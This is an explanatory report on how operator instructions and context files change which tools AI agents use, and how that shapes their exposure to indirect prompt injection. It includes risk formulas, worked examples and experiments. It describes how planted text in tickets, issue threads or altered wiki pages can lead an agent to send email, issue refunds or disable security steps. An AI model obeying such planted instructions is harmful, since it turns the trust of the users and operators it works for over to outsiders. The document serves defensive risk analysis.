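# How operator instructions steer AI agents' tool use and where that exposes them to attack

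## Agents, operator instructions and attack surfaces

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a file reader, takes in the result and decides what to do next. Companies that build products on agents usually give them standing instructions about which tools to use, when, and for what. A customer-service agent might be told to open the customer's message history before doing anything else, and a coding agent to check the project's issue tracker. These instructions help make the product work, but they also affect which text the agent reads most often. Strangers write some of that text, which gives attackers a chance to control what the agent does.

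The operator is the company or person that deploys a model in a product and sets its standing instructions. Operators usually put those instructions in a system prompt, which the product places before every conversation. A surface is any channel through which an outsider's text can reach the agent, such as email, web pages, issue threads or files. The agent's exposure on a surface is how often it reads attacker-controlled text there. Instruction-induced exposure is the difference an operator instruction makes to that exposure, compared with the same agent running without the instruction.

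### How an agent runs

A plain language model takes one input and returns one output. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that also keeps state over many turns, plans sequences of actions and changes its environment by calling tools or talking to other agents. OpenAI (2025) describes the mechanics in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and agents on other companies' models run in much the same way:

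1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a conversation. It contains the operator's instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The model writes a message. This may be an answer to the user, or it may be a tool call, meaning a request to run one of the listed tools with particular inputs.
3. If the message is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds whatever comes back to the conversation.
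4. The harness runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

The model normally chooses which tool to use. An operator can limit that choice in software by leaving a tool off the list or using a setting that fixes the tool in advance. A written instruction is weaker because it only adds text to the conversation, which may change the model's choice a lot, a little or not at all.

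The security problem arises when the harness adds a tool's result to the same conversation as the operator's instructions. That result might be a weather reading, or it might be a web page with a sentence addressed to any AI that reads it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow because the whole conversation reaches them as one sequence of tokens (small units of text). Labels on the messages help, but they don't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a tool's result.

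In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads while doing its task. Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of someone's input as a command. AI Engineer's *AI security* credits Greshake and collaborators with demonstrating the indirect form in 2023, using material that applications retrieved for themselves. The attacker never has to talk to the agent. Willison's plainest example is an email inbox, where anyone who knows the address can write to the assistant that reads it. An outsider can also file an issue in a public tracker on the code-hosting site GitHub and wait for a developer's agent to open it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), as agents get more tools and more outside data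 sources, the attack surface grows well beyond what a user's prompt could expose.

### Where the operator ranks

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow when instructions conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as "companies and individuals that access Claude's capabilities through our API", typically to build products. (An API is the interface through which other software calls the model.) Operators mostly address the model through the system prompt. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, and one person can be both.

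Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a manager, trusting it within limits. It should generally follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give that reason, but it should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions with more potential for harm. Users get somewhat less latitude than operators, and Anthropic gets more trust than either, though Askell and colleagues stress that the order is not strict. "Read the ticket thread first" is an innocuous instruction, so a model that behaves as intended has no reason to question it.

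OpenAI, which calls the operator the "developer", ranks instructions in more levels. In the October 2025 edition, root rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context alone is enough to override. Tool results come last and have no authority. What most people call the system prompt corresponds to the developer's message in this scheme, not the system message.

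OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition, which groups the rules around five values, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, although manipulation by third parties is now listed as a separate risk.

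The two companies treat tool results alike, in almost the same words. Askell and colleagues class search results, documents and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", and they want the model to treat any instructions inside them as information. OpenAI had the same rule in 2025, but it also let someone with higher authority delegate that authority to a tool result. In its example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include a step that disables two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and query that step. An operator who writes "do what the procedures page says" instead of "read the procedures page" has therefore told the agent to obey the page as well as read it, which could raise both the exposure and the chance that an attack works.

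All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the current edition that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line that KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) highlights, and Anthropic includes a similar caveat in its own document. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) describes a test, published by McCauley, Kan and Martin in July 2026, in which models departed from the expected order of priority, which places system instructions above user instructions and both above tool output.

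### Five ways to steer tool use

An operator who wants to influence an agent's choice of tools has five main options. The examples here are invented.

- Requiring a tool: "Always search the web before you answer." The agent should make the call even when it already knows the answer.
- Preferring a tool: "Use the help centre rather than web search where you can." The choice stays with the model, and a poor first result may send it to the web anyway.
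- Fixing an order: "Check the order record, then read the customer's emails." This settles what is already in the conversation when the agent makes each later decision.
- Limiting the number of calls: "Run no more than three searches per question." The cap says nothing about which three pages the agent ends up reading.
- Forbidding a tool: "Never open links in customer messages." In words alone, this closes a surface only as far as the model complies.

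A ban that lowers an agent's exposure on one surface can raise it on another. An agent barred from searching the web may read more of the ticket thread or the customer's attachments to answer a question, so the comparison has to cover everything the agent reads. Software can also enforce some limits that would otherwise be written only in prose. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that products record an agent's agreed scope in a structured form, with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and a latest time, so that the platform can check and enforce it.

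### Context files are not quite system prompts

Coding agents get much of their standing guidance from context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads from a project's code repository at the start of a session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 open-source repositories, covering the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. Median lengths ranged from about 335 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot, and developers tended to extend the files in small additions. Of the files whose content the researchers analysed, 75.9% included test procedures and 14.8% included security requirements.

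To the agent, a context file looks a lot like a system prompt because it is persistent, written in plain language, and present before the user asks for anything. But the company behind a coding product writes the system prompt, while the repository's maintainers usually write the context file, and they may never have met the person whose agent reads it.

In 2026, two Linux projects used instructions to AI agents to catch machine-written patches that no person had reviewed. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, reports that a maintainer of NetworkManager added a line to the project's AGENTS.md requiring any bot to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in its commit messages and other contributions. Automated checks then search each submission for the word. The systemd project had agents add a note to the top of its README file. A human must delete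 the note by hand before submitting. In both projects, the maintainers were giving standing instructions to agents run by strangers, and the method works only on agents that follow the file.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an AGENTS.md file that the agent reads through a tool has no authority of its own. It gets some from the user, because a request for a new feature is implicitly a request to respect the project's conventions. OpenAI also wanted the model to consider where a file came from, trusting an AGENTS.md in the working directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and not trusting a random web page at all. A harness could instead paste the file into a higher-ranking message, where it would be much closer to a true operator instruction.

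Evidence from context files transfers only partly to system prompts. If a line in AGENTS.md changes which tools an agent calls, a line in a system prompt probably can too, perhaps more strongly because system prompts rank higher. The size of the effect may not carry over, especially since coding agents work with files and shell commands that a support agent may never touch. Context files are also an attack surface, because anyone who gets a change accepted into the repository, or persuades a developer to download a hostile repository, can write the agent's standing instructions.

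### A support agent and its tickets

Suppose a shop that sells kitchen appliances deploys an agent to answer support requests. The agent can read tickets, look up orders, search the shop's help centre and the web, send email and issue refunds. Its system prompt includes the line "Read the ticket thread first." This setup is ordinary, and Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, lists tickets, documents and query results as routes for indirect injection.

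| What the agent reads | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Messages in the ticket thread | The customer, anyone copied in, and anyone who can email the support address |
| Attachments and forwarded mail in the thread | Whoever wrote the original, possibly unknown to the customer |
| Internal notes in the thread | Staff, and any software with access to the ticket |
| Order record | The shop's systems, plus the customer in fields such as the delivery note |
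| Help-centre articles | Staff |
| Web search results | Anyone with a website |

The thread is hard to classify because it spans three rows, yet one tool call returns all of it at once. A staff note may sit directly below a customer's message, and a customer can type something that looks like a staff note. Vetting the customer isn't enough, because an honest customer can forward a document that someone else has tampered with. For this reason, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of documentation for an AI agent, warns that the content is a threat surface, "not just the sender".

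The instruction to read the whole thread first adds exposure on tickets the agent could have handled without reading it. For "where is my parcel?", an agent without the instruction might take the order number from the ticket's summary and go straight to the order record. With the instruction, it opens the whole thread every time. For a disputed refund, the instruction probably adds no exposure, since the agent would have to read the thread anyway to learn what the dispute is about. The word "first" may matter too, because text that enters the conversation early is present for every later decision, including whether to issue a refund.

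The shop can't drop the thread, because it contains the task. In *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, alokrm (2026) argues that a support assistant asked to summarise a ticket needs to read it, but a request in the ticket to send email does not give the assistant permission to do so. The application's code should check that permission, so that the limit holds even if the model tries to act on the request.

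### From instruction to harm

An operator instruction leads to harm through planted text only if the instruction changes the agent's tool use, that tool use brings the agent into contact with the planted text, the text compromises the agent, and the compromise causes harm. The shop's agent may ignore "read the ticket thread first", or it may already read every thread, and in either case the instruction doesn't change its tool use. If the agent does read more threads, it encounters planted text only if an attacker has written in one of them. An instruction that makes the agent read twice as many staff-only articles adds very little exposure to outsiders.

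An agent is compromised when it obeys the planted text. Its susceptibility is the chance that it will do so once it has read the text, and this depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the defences in place. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives an outsider's text the trust that belongs to its principals, the people it is supposed to act for. Chu classified the papers alone, so the claim that every attack has this cause deserves some caution, but it fits Willison's account of why returned text can act as an instruction.

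OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains, using terms from older security engineering, that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the shop, the ticket thread is a source, and email and refunds are sinks. Without those sinks, a planted request for another customer's order history may still fool the agent, but the agent has no tool for emailing that history to the attacker.

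Each link needs its own evidence. An operator cannot infer how often attackers write in its tickets from proof that agents follow tool instructions. In laboratory tests where researchers put the planted text in front of the agent themselves, a high rate of successful attacks does not show that any instruction led the agent to that text. An operator with an estimate for each link can combine them to calculate how much an instruction adds to the risk.

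## How tool use enters a calculation of risk

Since the early 2000s, security researchers have tried to measure how open a system is to attack. Their best-known measures count the ways in but not how often anyone uses them. That makes sense for an ordinary server, because an attacker can connect to an open port at any time. But text planted in a web page does nothing to an agent until the agent reads it, so the risk depends directly on what the agent reads and how often.

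### Measures that count ways in

Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* scores versions of Microsoft Windows by their "attack opportunities", features that attackers are likely to exploit. It lists 20 kinds of feature, including open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone may change, and gives each instance a weight. An open socket adds 1.0 to the score. A named pipe, another channel between programs, adds only 0.8 because outsiders can't usually reach one over the internet. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3, and following Microsoft's security checklist lowered the score to 395.4.

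The researchers wanted to compare versions of the same system, so they did not need to assign probabilities to attacks. They also warned against reading too much into the total score, since two systems with the same score can be vulnerable to attack in entirely different places.

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) made the method more systematic. They count three kinds of resource: the functions through which data enters or leaves a program, the channels an attacker can connect to, and stored items such as files that both the program and an outsider can touch. They argue that a plain count would mislead because some resources are far more useful to an attacker than others, so they weight each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of getting access. A function that runs with full privileges and needs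 no login gets a high weight. To check the approach, they surveyed 20 expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. A large score means that attackers could probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and more damage, not that the code has many flaws.

Neither score accounts for how often an entry point is ordinarily used. One that its owner uses once a year counts as much as one in constant use, provided the privileges and access rules match. That is reasonable when the attacker supplies the traffic, but in one of Howard and colleagues' own examples, a flaw in how Windows displayed web content, the attack depends on what the victim does. The victim has to request a page from the attacker's site in one version, and view or preview an email in another. Someone who never browses the web is safe from the malicious page, however open the machine's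 configuration. Indirect prompt injection depends on the victim's behaviour in the same way, because the agent has to read the attacker's text.

Published "attack surface" figures may not measure the same thing. Security professionals have different ideas of what the phrase means, which led Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues to review the literature in *Attack Surface Definitions*.

### Measures that count use

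For decades, reliability engineers have accounted for how often each of a system's operations is used. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended allocating development and testing effort according to an operational profile, a list of everything a system does with the probability of each operation. If testing has to stop early, the most-used operations will already have had the most testing.

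Musa's example in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999) is a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. Fax calls made up 15% of its operations, so they got 15% of the test cases. Recovery from a hardware failure made up only one operation in a million. Tests allocated by use alone would almost never cover it, so Musa also allocated tests by criticality.

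The idea applies only partly to agents. Heavy use multiplies the effect of a weakness in an agent, as it does in a phone service. But unlike failures in a phone service, which nobody chooses, attacks on an agent occur where the attacker decides to plant text.

Crash records connect use with security more directly. A crashing program can save a stack trace, which lists the functions it was running. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if a user's activity can crash a piece of code, outside input can probably reach it. They marked every Windows 8 binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in a crash, whether it appeared once or thousands of times. The marked binaries made up 48.4% of the total and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

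Theisen, Krishna and Williams (2015), in *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*, counted how often each file appeared in stack traces from crashes of the Firefox browser, using about a million file references. Files that appeared at least once made up 8.4% of the code base and included 72.1% of the files with known vulnerabilities. Files that appeared at least 140 times made up only 1.6% of the code base and included 41.4% of the files with known vulnerabilities. Across all of Firefox, one file in 152 had a known vulnerability, compared with about one in 18 of the files that appeared at least once and one in six of those that appeared at least 140 times.

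Frequency helped locate flaws, but a reviewer who read only the busiest files would have missed more than half of the vulnerable ones. In the decision tree the researchers built to predict vulnerable files, the best predictor was the number of people who had edited a file, and crash counts came second. Crash counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since a file may crash often because it is badly written.

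Traffic matters for an agent because every extra read gives an attack another chance to reach the model. The same model usually sits behind every surface, with much the same weakness to planted instructions. Firefox differs because each file has its own flaws, and crashes hint at where they are.

### The expected-harm formula

An agent's expected harm over a given period is a sum over its surfaces:

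H = Σ n_s × a_s × q_s × c_s

For each surface s:

- n_s is the number of times the agent reads from it.
- a_s is the chance that a read contains an attack.
- q_s is the chance that the attack succeeds once the agent has read it.
- c_s is the average cost of a success.

The product of n and a is the agent's exposure on that surface, and q is its susceptibility. Musa's profile corresponds to n. Manadhata and colleagues use weights equal to damage divided by effort. Damage corresponds roughly to c, and effort is roughly the inverse of a, because attackers plant more text where access is easy. Success rates from laboratory attacks estimate only q.

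An operator instruction about tools mainly changes n. If m_s is the number of reads with the instruction and the other terms stay the same, the change in expected harm is:

ΔH = Σ (m_s − n_s) × a_s × q_s × c_s

Surfaces that the agent reads less often because of the instruction contribute negative amounts.

The other terms can change too. An instruction to obey a page, and not just read it, may raise q as well as n. The added reads may also differ from the old ones. If an agent that opened only the threads its user pointed to now opens every thread, it will probably see more posts by strangers, which raises a. In such cases the operator has to calculate H with and without the instruction and subtract.

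Some operators care less about the average than about whether anything goes wrong at all. If n_s now stands for the reads in one session, the chance of at least one compromise in that session is:

P = 1 − Π (1 − a_s × q_s)^n_s

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the surfaces are multiplied together. This formula holds only if reads are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Calculating expected harm doesn't require independence, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked.

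### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent can read web pages and issue threads on a public tracker, and its operator adds the line "Check the issue tracker before you search." Issue-thread reads rise from 0.2 to 1.5 per session, and web reads fall from 1.0 to 0.4. One in 1,000 issue-thread reads exposes the agent to an attack, and 5% of those attacks succeed. For web reads, the rate is one in 2,000, and 3% of the attacks succeed. These figures are invented.

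| Over 1,000 sessions | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-thread reads | 200 | 1,500 |
| Web reads | 1,000 | 400 |
| Attacks read in issue threads | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Attacks read on the web | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected compromises through issue threads | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| Expected compromises through the web | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Total expected compromises | 0.025 | 0.081 |
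| Issue threads' share of the total | 40% | 93% |

The agent reads 58% more outside text, but expected compromises more than triple, from one in 40,000 sessions to about one in 12,000. Most of the additional reads are on the surface where each read is over three times as likely to lead to a compromise.

An operator who doubts every one of these probabilities can still use the calculation to tell whether the instruction helps or hurts. The instruction adds 1.3 issue-thread reads per session and removes 0.6 web reads, so it raises expected harm whenever an issue-thread read is more than about 46% as dangerous as a web read. The operator only has to compare the two dangers to decide this, and Howard and colleagues observed that security analysts are more willing and able to rank threats against each other than to give absolute numbers.

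Danger also depends on how much harm a compromise does, which the table leaves out. With the invented figures, the instruction would lower expected harm if a compromise through the web did more than about seven times as much harm as one through an issue thread. That could happen if, for example, the agent searches the web only during tasks that give it access to customer data.

If reads are independent, the chance of at least one compromise over the 1,000 sessions rises from about 2.5% to 7.8%. Real reads often aren't independent, because many sessions may open the same thread. In an extreme case, every issue-thread read is of one pinned thread, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned. The expected number of compromises through issue threads is still 0.075, but the chance of any falls from about 7% to at most 0.1%, and if any occur, the operator should expect about 75. An instruction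 that sends every session to the same page therefore makes compromises less likely but much more numerous when they happen, which matters to an operator who could recover from one compromise but not 75.

### Defending the busiest surface first

Defending whatever an agent reads most works for the coding agent in the example, because it reads issue threads most and nearly all of its risk comes from them. The same rule can fail badly for other agents.

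Suppose the same agent also reads the company's internal documentation 5,000 times in those 1,000 sessions. If only staff can write there, a is close to zero, and the documentation adds almost nothing to the risk even though the agent reads it more than any other surface. An operator should still check whether outsiders' text gets in, since employees routinely paste customers' emails and outside web pages into internal documents.

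A rarely used attack surface can also carry more risk than a frequently used one. Suppose the agent handles a supplier's letter changing its bank details once in 1,000 sessions, and the harness lets it approve payments only then. If one such letter in 100 contains an attack and 5% of those attacks succeed, the operator expects 0.0005 compromises per 1,000 sessions, compared with 0.075 from issue threads. But if each compromise from a letter does 1,000 times as much harm, the expected harm from letters is more than six times that from issue threads. Musa made the same allowance for hardware recovery.

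The useful figure for deciding where to spend money is the harm a defence removes divided by its cost. Ranking risks by expected harm isn't enough, even if the ranking is correct, because a cheap filter that removes half of a moderate risk may be a better purchase than an expensive one that removes a tenth of a large risk.

Concentrating risk on one surface can make it easier to reduce. Without the instruction, the coding agent's risk is split 40 to 60 between two surfaces, and a filter on one doesn't protect the other. The instruction raises the total risk but puts 93% of it in issue threads, where a single filter can cover it. If that filter stops 90% of attacks, total expected compromises fall from 0.081 to 0.0135, which is lower than the original 0.025.

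That comparison overstates the instruction's benefit, because the operator could have bought a filter without using the instruction. The same filter on the web, with no instruction, leaves 0.0115 expected compromises, slightly fewer than the 0.0135 with both. With these figures, the instruction and one filter do better than the filter alone only if the filter stops more than about 93% of attacks.

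If the agent can do its work from the issue tracker, the operator can remove the web search tool, which eliminates the remaining 0.006. The filter on issue threads then needs to stop only about 83% of attacks for the instructed agent to do better than the uninstructed one with its own filter. Concentrating tool use helps most when it lets the operator close off a route of attack, which is also how the Windows checklists lowered their scores.

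However, an operator who relies on one filter has more to lose if it fails. Wording that gets past the filter works in almost every session, and attackers can keep trying variants until they find one that does. A filter's success rate against a fixed set of old attacks therefore poorly predicts how well it will stop people who are trying to beat it.

### When attackers follow the traffic

So far a has been constant, which assumes that attackers don't respond to where agents read. Suppose a grows in proportion to n, so that doubling the reads on a surface also doubles the share that are poisoned. Expected compromises on each surface then grow with the square of n. Issue-thread reads rise 7.5-fold in the example, so compromises there rise about 56-fold, to 0.56 per 1,000 sessions. The web's contribution falls to 0.002. The total is about seven times the 0.081 in the table. If attackers respond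 less strongly and a grows with the square root of n, the total is about 0.21.

A single operator's instruction probably won't have this effect. Someone who plants text in public issue trackers is probably targeting many agents at once, and one company's agent is a small part of that traffic. The response is more plausible if the company is worth attacking by itself, or if thousands of products carry the same instruction because their operators copied the same template. With a shared template, each operator's risk depends partly on other operators' prompts.

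A small attacker-defender model shows what this means for defence. Attackers have a fixed amount of effort, enough to produce the attack rates in the example, and can move it freely between issue threads and the web. The same effort produces the same attack rate on either surface. The operator can use its screening capacity to stop every attack on one surface, or split it and stop a fraction on each. Every compromise does the same damage. Attackers who respond to the screening see how the operator has split it, then put all their effort where it will do the most damage.

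| | Best split if attackers stay put (issues / web) | Compromises if they do stay | Compromises if they move | Best split if attackers respond (issues / web) | Compromises with that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0% / 100% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 25% / 75% | 0.011 |
| With the instruction | 100% / 0% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 86% / 14% | 0.016 |

If attackers don't change targets in response to screening, the operator should put all its screening capacity on the surface with the larger expected harm. The instruction moves that surface from the web to issue threads, so an operator who adds it but keeps screening the web is protecting the wrong surface. If attackers do respond, screening only one surface sends them to the other. The operator then does best by dividing the capacity so that the two surfaces are equally rewarding to attack.

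In this model, each surface's share of the screening is proportional to n × q × c, the reward an attacker gets for reaching it. This resembles Musa's rule of testing in proportion to use and criticality, although the reason is different. The result also depends on how much screening capacity the operator has. With half the capacity, the operator should still use all of it on issue threads, because even half-screened threads would reward an attacker about three times as much as the unscreened web.

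With the instruction, hedging through the 86/14 split leaves 0.016 expected compromises whatever the attackers do, while full screening of issue threads leaves 0.006 if they stay and 0.018 if they move. Hedging is therefore better only if the operator thinks the attackers are at least 79% likely to move. Without the instruction, that threshold is 25%, because the two surfaces are closer in value and a wrong guess does more harm relative to the hedge.

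Real attackers can't move their effort so freely. Posting an issue requires only a free account, while getting a page into an agent's search results may take weeks, and someone who is good at one may be bad at the other. Attackers also have to know what the agent reads. Operators can keep a system prompt private, though an attacker may infer parts of it by watching what the agent does. Anyone can read the context files in open repositories, and an attacker could use them to find out which trackers and documents the maintainers tell agents to open.

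## Experiments on whether instructions change which tools agents use

Researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an operator instruction to measure how many reads the instruction adds or removes. Few have done this, and the best experiments involve coding agents and their context files. A larger group of experiments gives an agent several tools that could all do the job, then varies the tools' descriptions or which tool is listed first. Those results show which other influences on tool choice an operator's wording has to outweigh.

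### The same tasks with and without a context file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four pairings of a coding agent with a model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built from GitHub issues in 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a context file, so each agent first wrote one using the setup command its maker recommends. The researchers also built 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already committed a context file. On the new tasks, they compared three conditions: no file, a file the agent had written, and the developers' file. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and a task counted as solved if the agent's changes passed a set of tests.

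These are the results on the 138 new tasks, first without a file and then with the developers' file:

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% → 70.3% | 40.7 → 45.3 | $1.15 → $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% → 68.1% | 12.1 → 13.6 | $0.38 → $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% → 55.8% | 40.6 → 46.6 | $0.18 → $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% → 53.6% | 31.5 → 32.8 | $0.13 → $0.15 |

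The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The files written by the agents lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and half a point on SWE-bench Lite, which was not statistically significant either. Both kinds of file raised costs by a statistically significant amount, averaging 19% with the developers' files and, with the agents' files, 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

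The money went on extra work. With a context file present, the agents ran more tests, searched, read and wrote more files, and used project-specific tools more. The agents and tasks were the same in both conditions, so the files probably caused these changes.

The developers' files averaged 641 words in about ten sections, and the experiment added or removed the whole file, so it is harder to tell which lines were responsible. To narrow this down, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted one category of content at a time from the agent-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the instructions on testing, the cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite. Deleting the instructions on tools and setup cut the cost to $0.27 on SWE-bench Lite but made no real difference on the new tasks. No deletion changed the success rate significantly. Cost is only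 a rough measure of tool use, since it also includes the model's reasoning and loading the file itself, but the result for testing is consistent with the rise in test runs.

GPT-5.1 mini also issued several commands to find the context files and then read them, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already loaded them into the conversation. No line in the files seems to have requested this. The researchers saw this behavior only when such files existed, so the mere presence of a context file can lead to extra reads.

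### How much naming a tool adds

Agents in the study called uv, a program that installs Python packages and manages project environments, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and under 0.05.

The difference between the "mentioned" and "not mentioned" figures is not simply the effect of the instruction. It partly reflects differences between projects, because developers mention uv in projects that use it. Such a project usually has configuration files in uv's format, and often a README with uv commands, so an agent might well use uv even without a context file. In a project that relies on a different package manager, an agent has little reason to call uv whatever the context file contains.

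Comparing the same tasks with and without a file avoids this problem, and the agents still used uv and repository-specific tools more when they had a file. This supports the claim that the file causes agents to use these tools more, but the size of the effect is less certain. Suppose that on uv projects the agents would have called uv 0.6 times per task without any file (an invented figure). The file would then add 1.0 calls per task, and an operator who entered 1.6 in the formula would overstate the effect by 60%.

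Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow the instructions in context files, and both comparisons support this conclusion. But the instructions about uv were easy to follow, because the test environment had uv installed, the tool suited the job, and presumably nothing else in the conversation gave the agents a reason not to use it.

The experiment also gives almost no evidence on exposure to outsiders. The agents had internet access, but web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls. Claude Code took between 41 and 57 steps per task, so at that rate it would have used the web at most about once every two tasks. The agents had little reason to open an issue tracker, because the researchers had removed the projects' commit history and links to remote copies and had put a description of the problem in the prompt. The additional reading was mostly of files already in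 the repository, which outsiders can change only with a maintainer's approval. A context file that told agents to check the tracker or search for similar bugs might have affected exposure much more, but nobody has tested one.

### A warning about a slow test suite

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the guidance reached the agent. The experiment used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects, although Claude Code attempted only 15 of them for budget reasons. Each agent tried each task three times in each of three conditions, which produced 288 scored runs:

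- The agent got no guidance.
- The agent got the full text of the project's AGENTS.md file at the start.
- The agent got a short hint to consult a set of wiki pages, which it could open when it wanted.

Khatri put the AGENTS.md text in Claude Code's system prompt, so this condition comes close to a true operator instruction. Codex has no setting for adding text to the system prompt, so Khatri put it before the user's request instead.

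Claude Code solved 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with either the full file or the wiki. Codex solved 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the wiki. None of these differences was significant, and Khatri estimates that any true difference is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those bounds deserve some caution, because in Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the runs that narrowly failed, Khatri found that the agents had made programming mistakes, such as choosing the wrong design, that no fact in a context file would have fixed.

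The agents may have worked differently even though their success rates didn't change. In one of the projects, a compiler called opshin, AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the warning in its system prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text on a wiki page. The average attempt took 45 minutes without guidance and 34 minutes with it in either place. With the warning, the agent tended to run only the tests relevant to its change.

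This result is suggestive at best. Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, in one project, and the number of full runs fell on only three of four tasks (p = 0.25). Codex took about as long in every condition, and it averaged 32 tool calls across all its tasks with or without guidance.

If the effect is real, operators would need to check their prompts for more than explicit instructions. The line about the test suite only states a fact, from which the agent has to infer what to do, so an operator who searches a prompt for words like "always" and "never" would miss it. Similarly, a remark in a support agent's prompt that the help centre is often out of date could lead the agent to search the web more often, even if the prompt doesn't mention web search.

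### When only the system prompt changes

Context files are convenient to study because they are public and easy to remove. Fewer experiments test system prompts, and most of those don't measure which tools the agent chose.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, gave five models a web search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, with a system prompt saying that they could use the tools but didn't have to. The share of questions on which a model called a tool ranged from 7% to 83%, and both the lowest and highest rates came from Qwen3 models. An instruction that made these two models call a tool every time would add calls on 93% of questions for the model with the lowest rate and 17% for the one with the highest. The same instruction can therefore add very different amounts of exposure to attack, depending on how often the model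 already calls tools.

The researchers also wrote a prompt that encouraged searching because obscure facts are easy to get wrong from memory. They used it mainly alongside their own method, which changes the model's internal activity rather than its instructions. On the Qwen3 model that rarely used tools, the method raised the call rate from 7% to 82%. With live web search, it raised accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 29% to 56%, and adding the prompt brought accuracy to 58%. An operator might tell an agent to search more for gains like these, even if doing so exposes it to more attacks.

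The method strongly affected whether the model called a tool but had little effect on which one it chose. Of the calls the Qwen3 model made on arithmetic problems, 99% still went to the calculator. Gemma and gpt-oss hardly ever chose Python, however strongly the researchers pushed them to use tools. If written encouragement works similarly, a general line such as "make full use of your tools" will mostly add calls to the tools a model already favours. An operator then couldn't predict from the wording alone how it would affect each attack surface.

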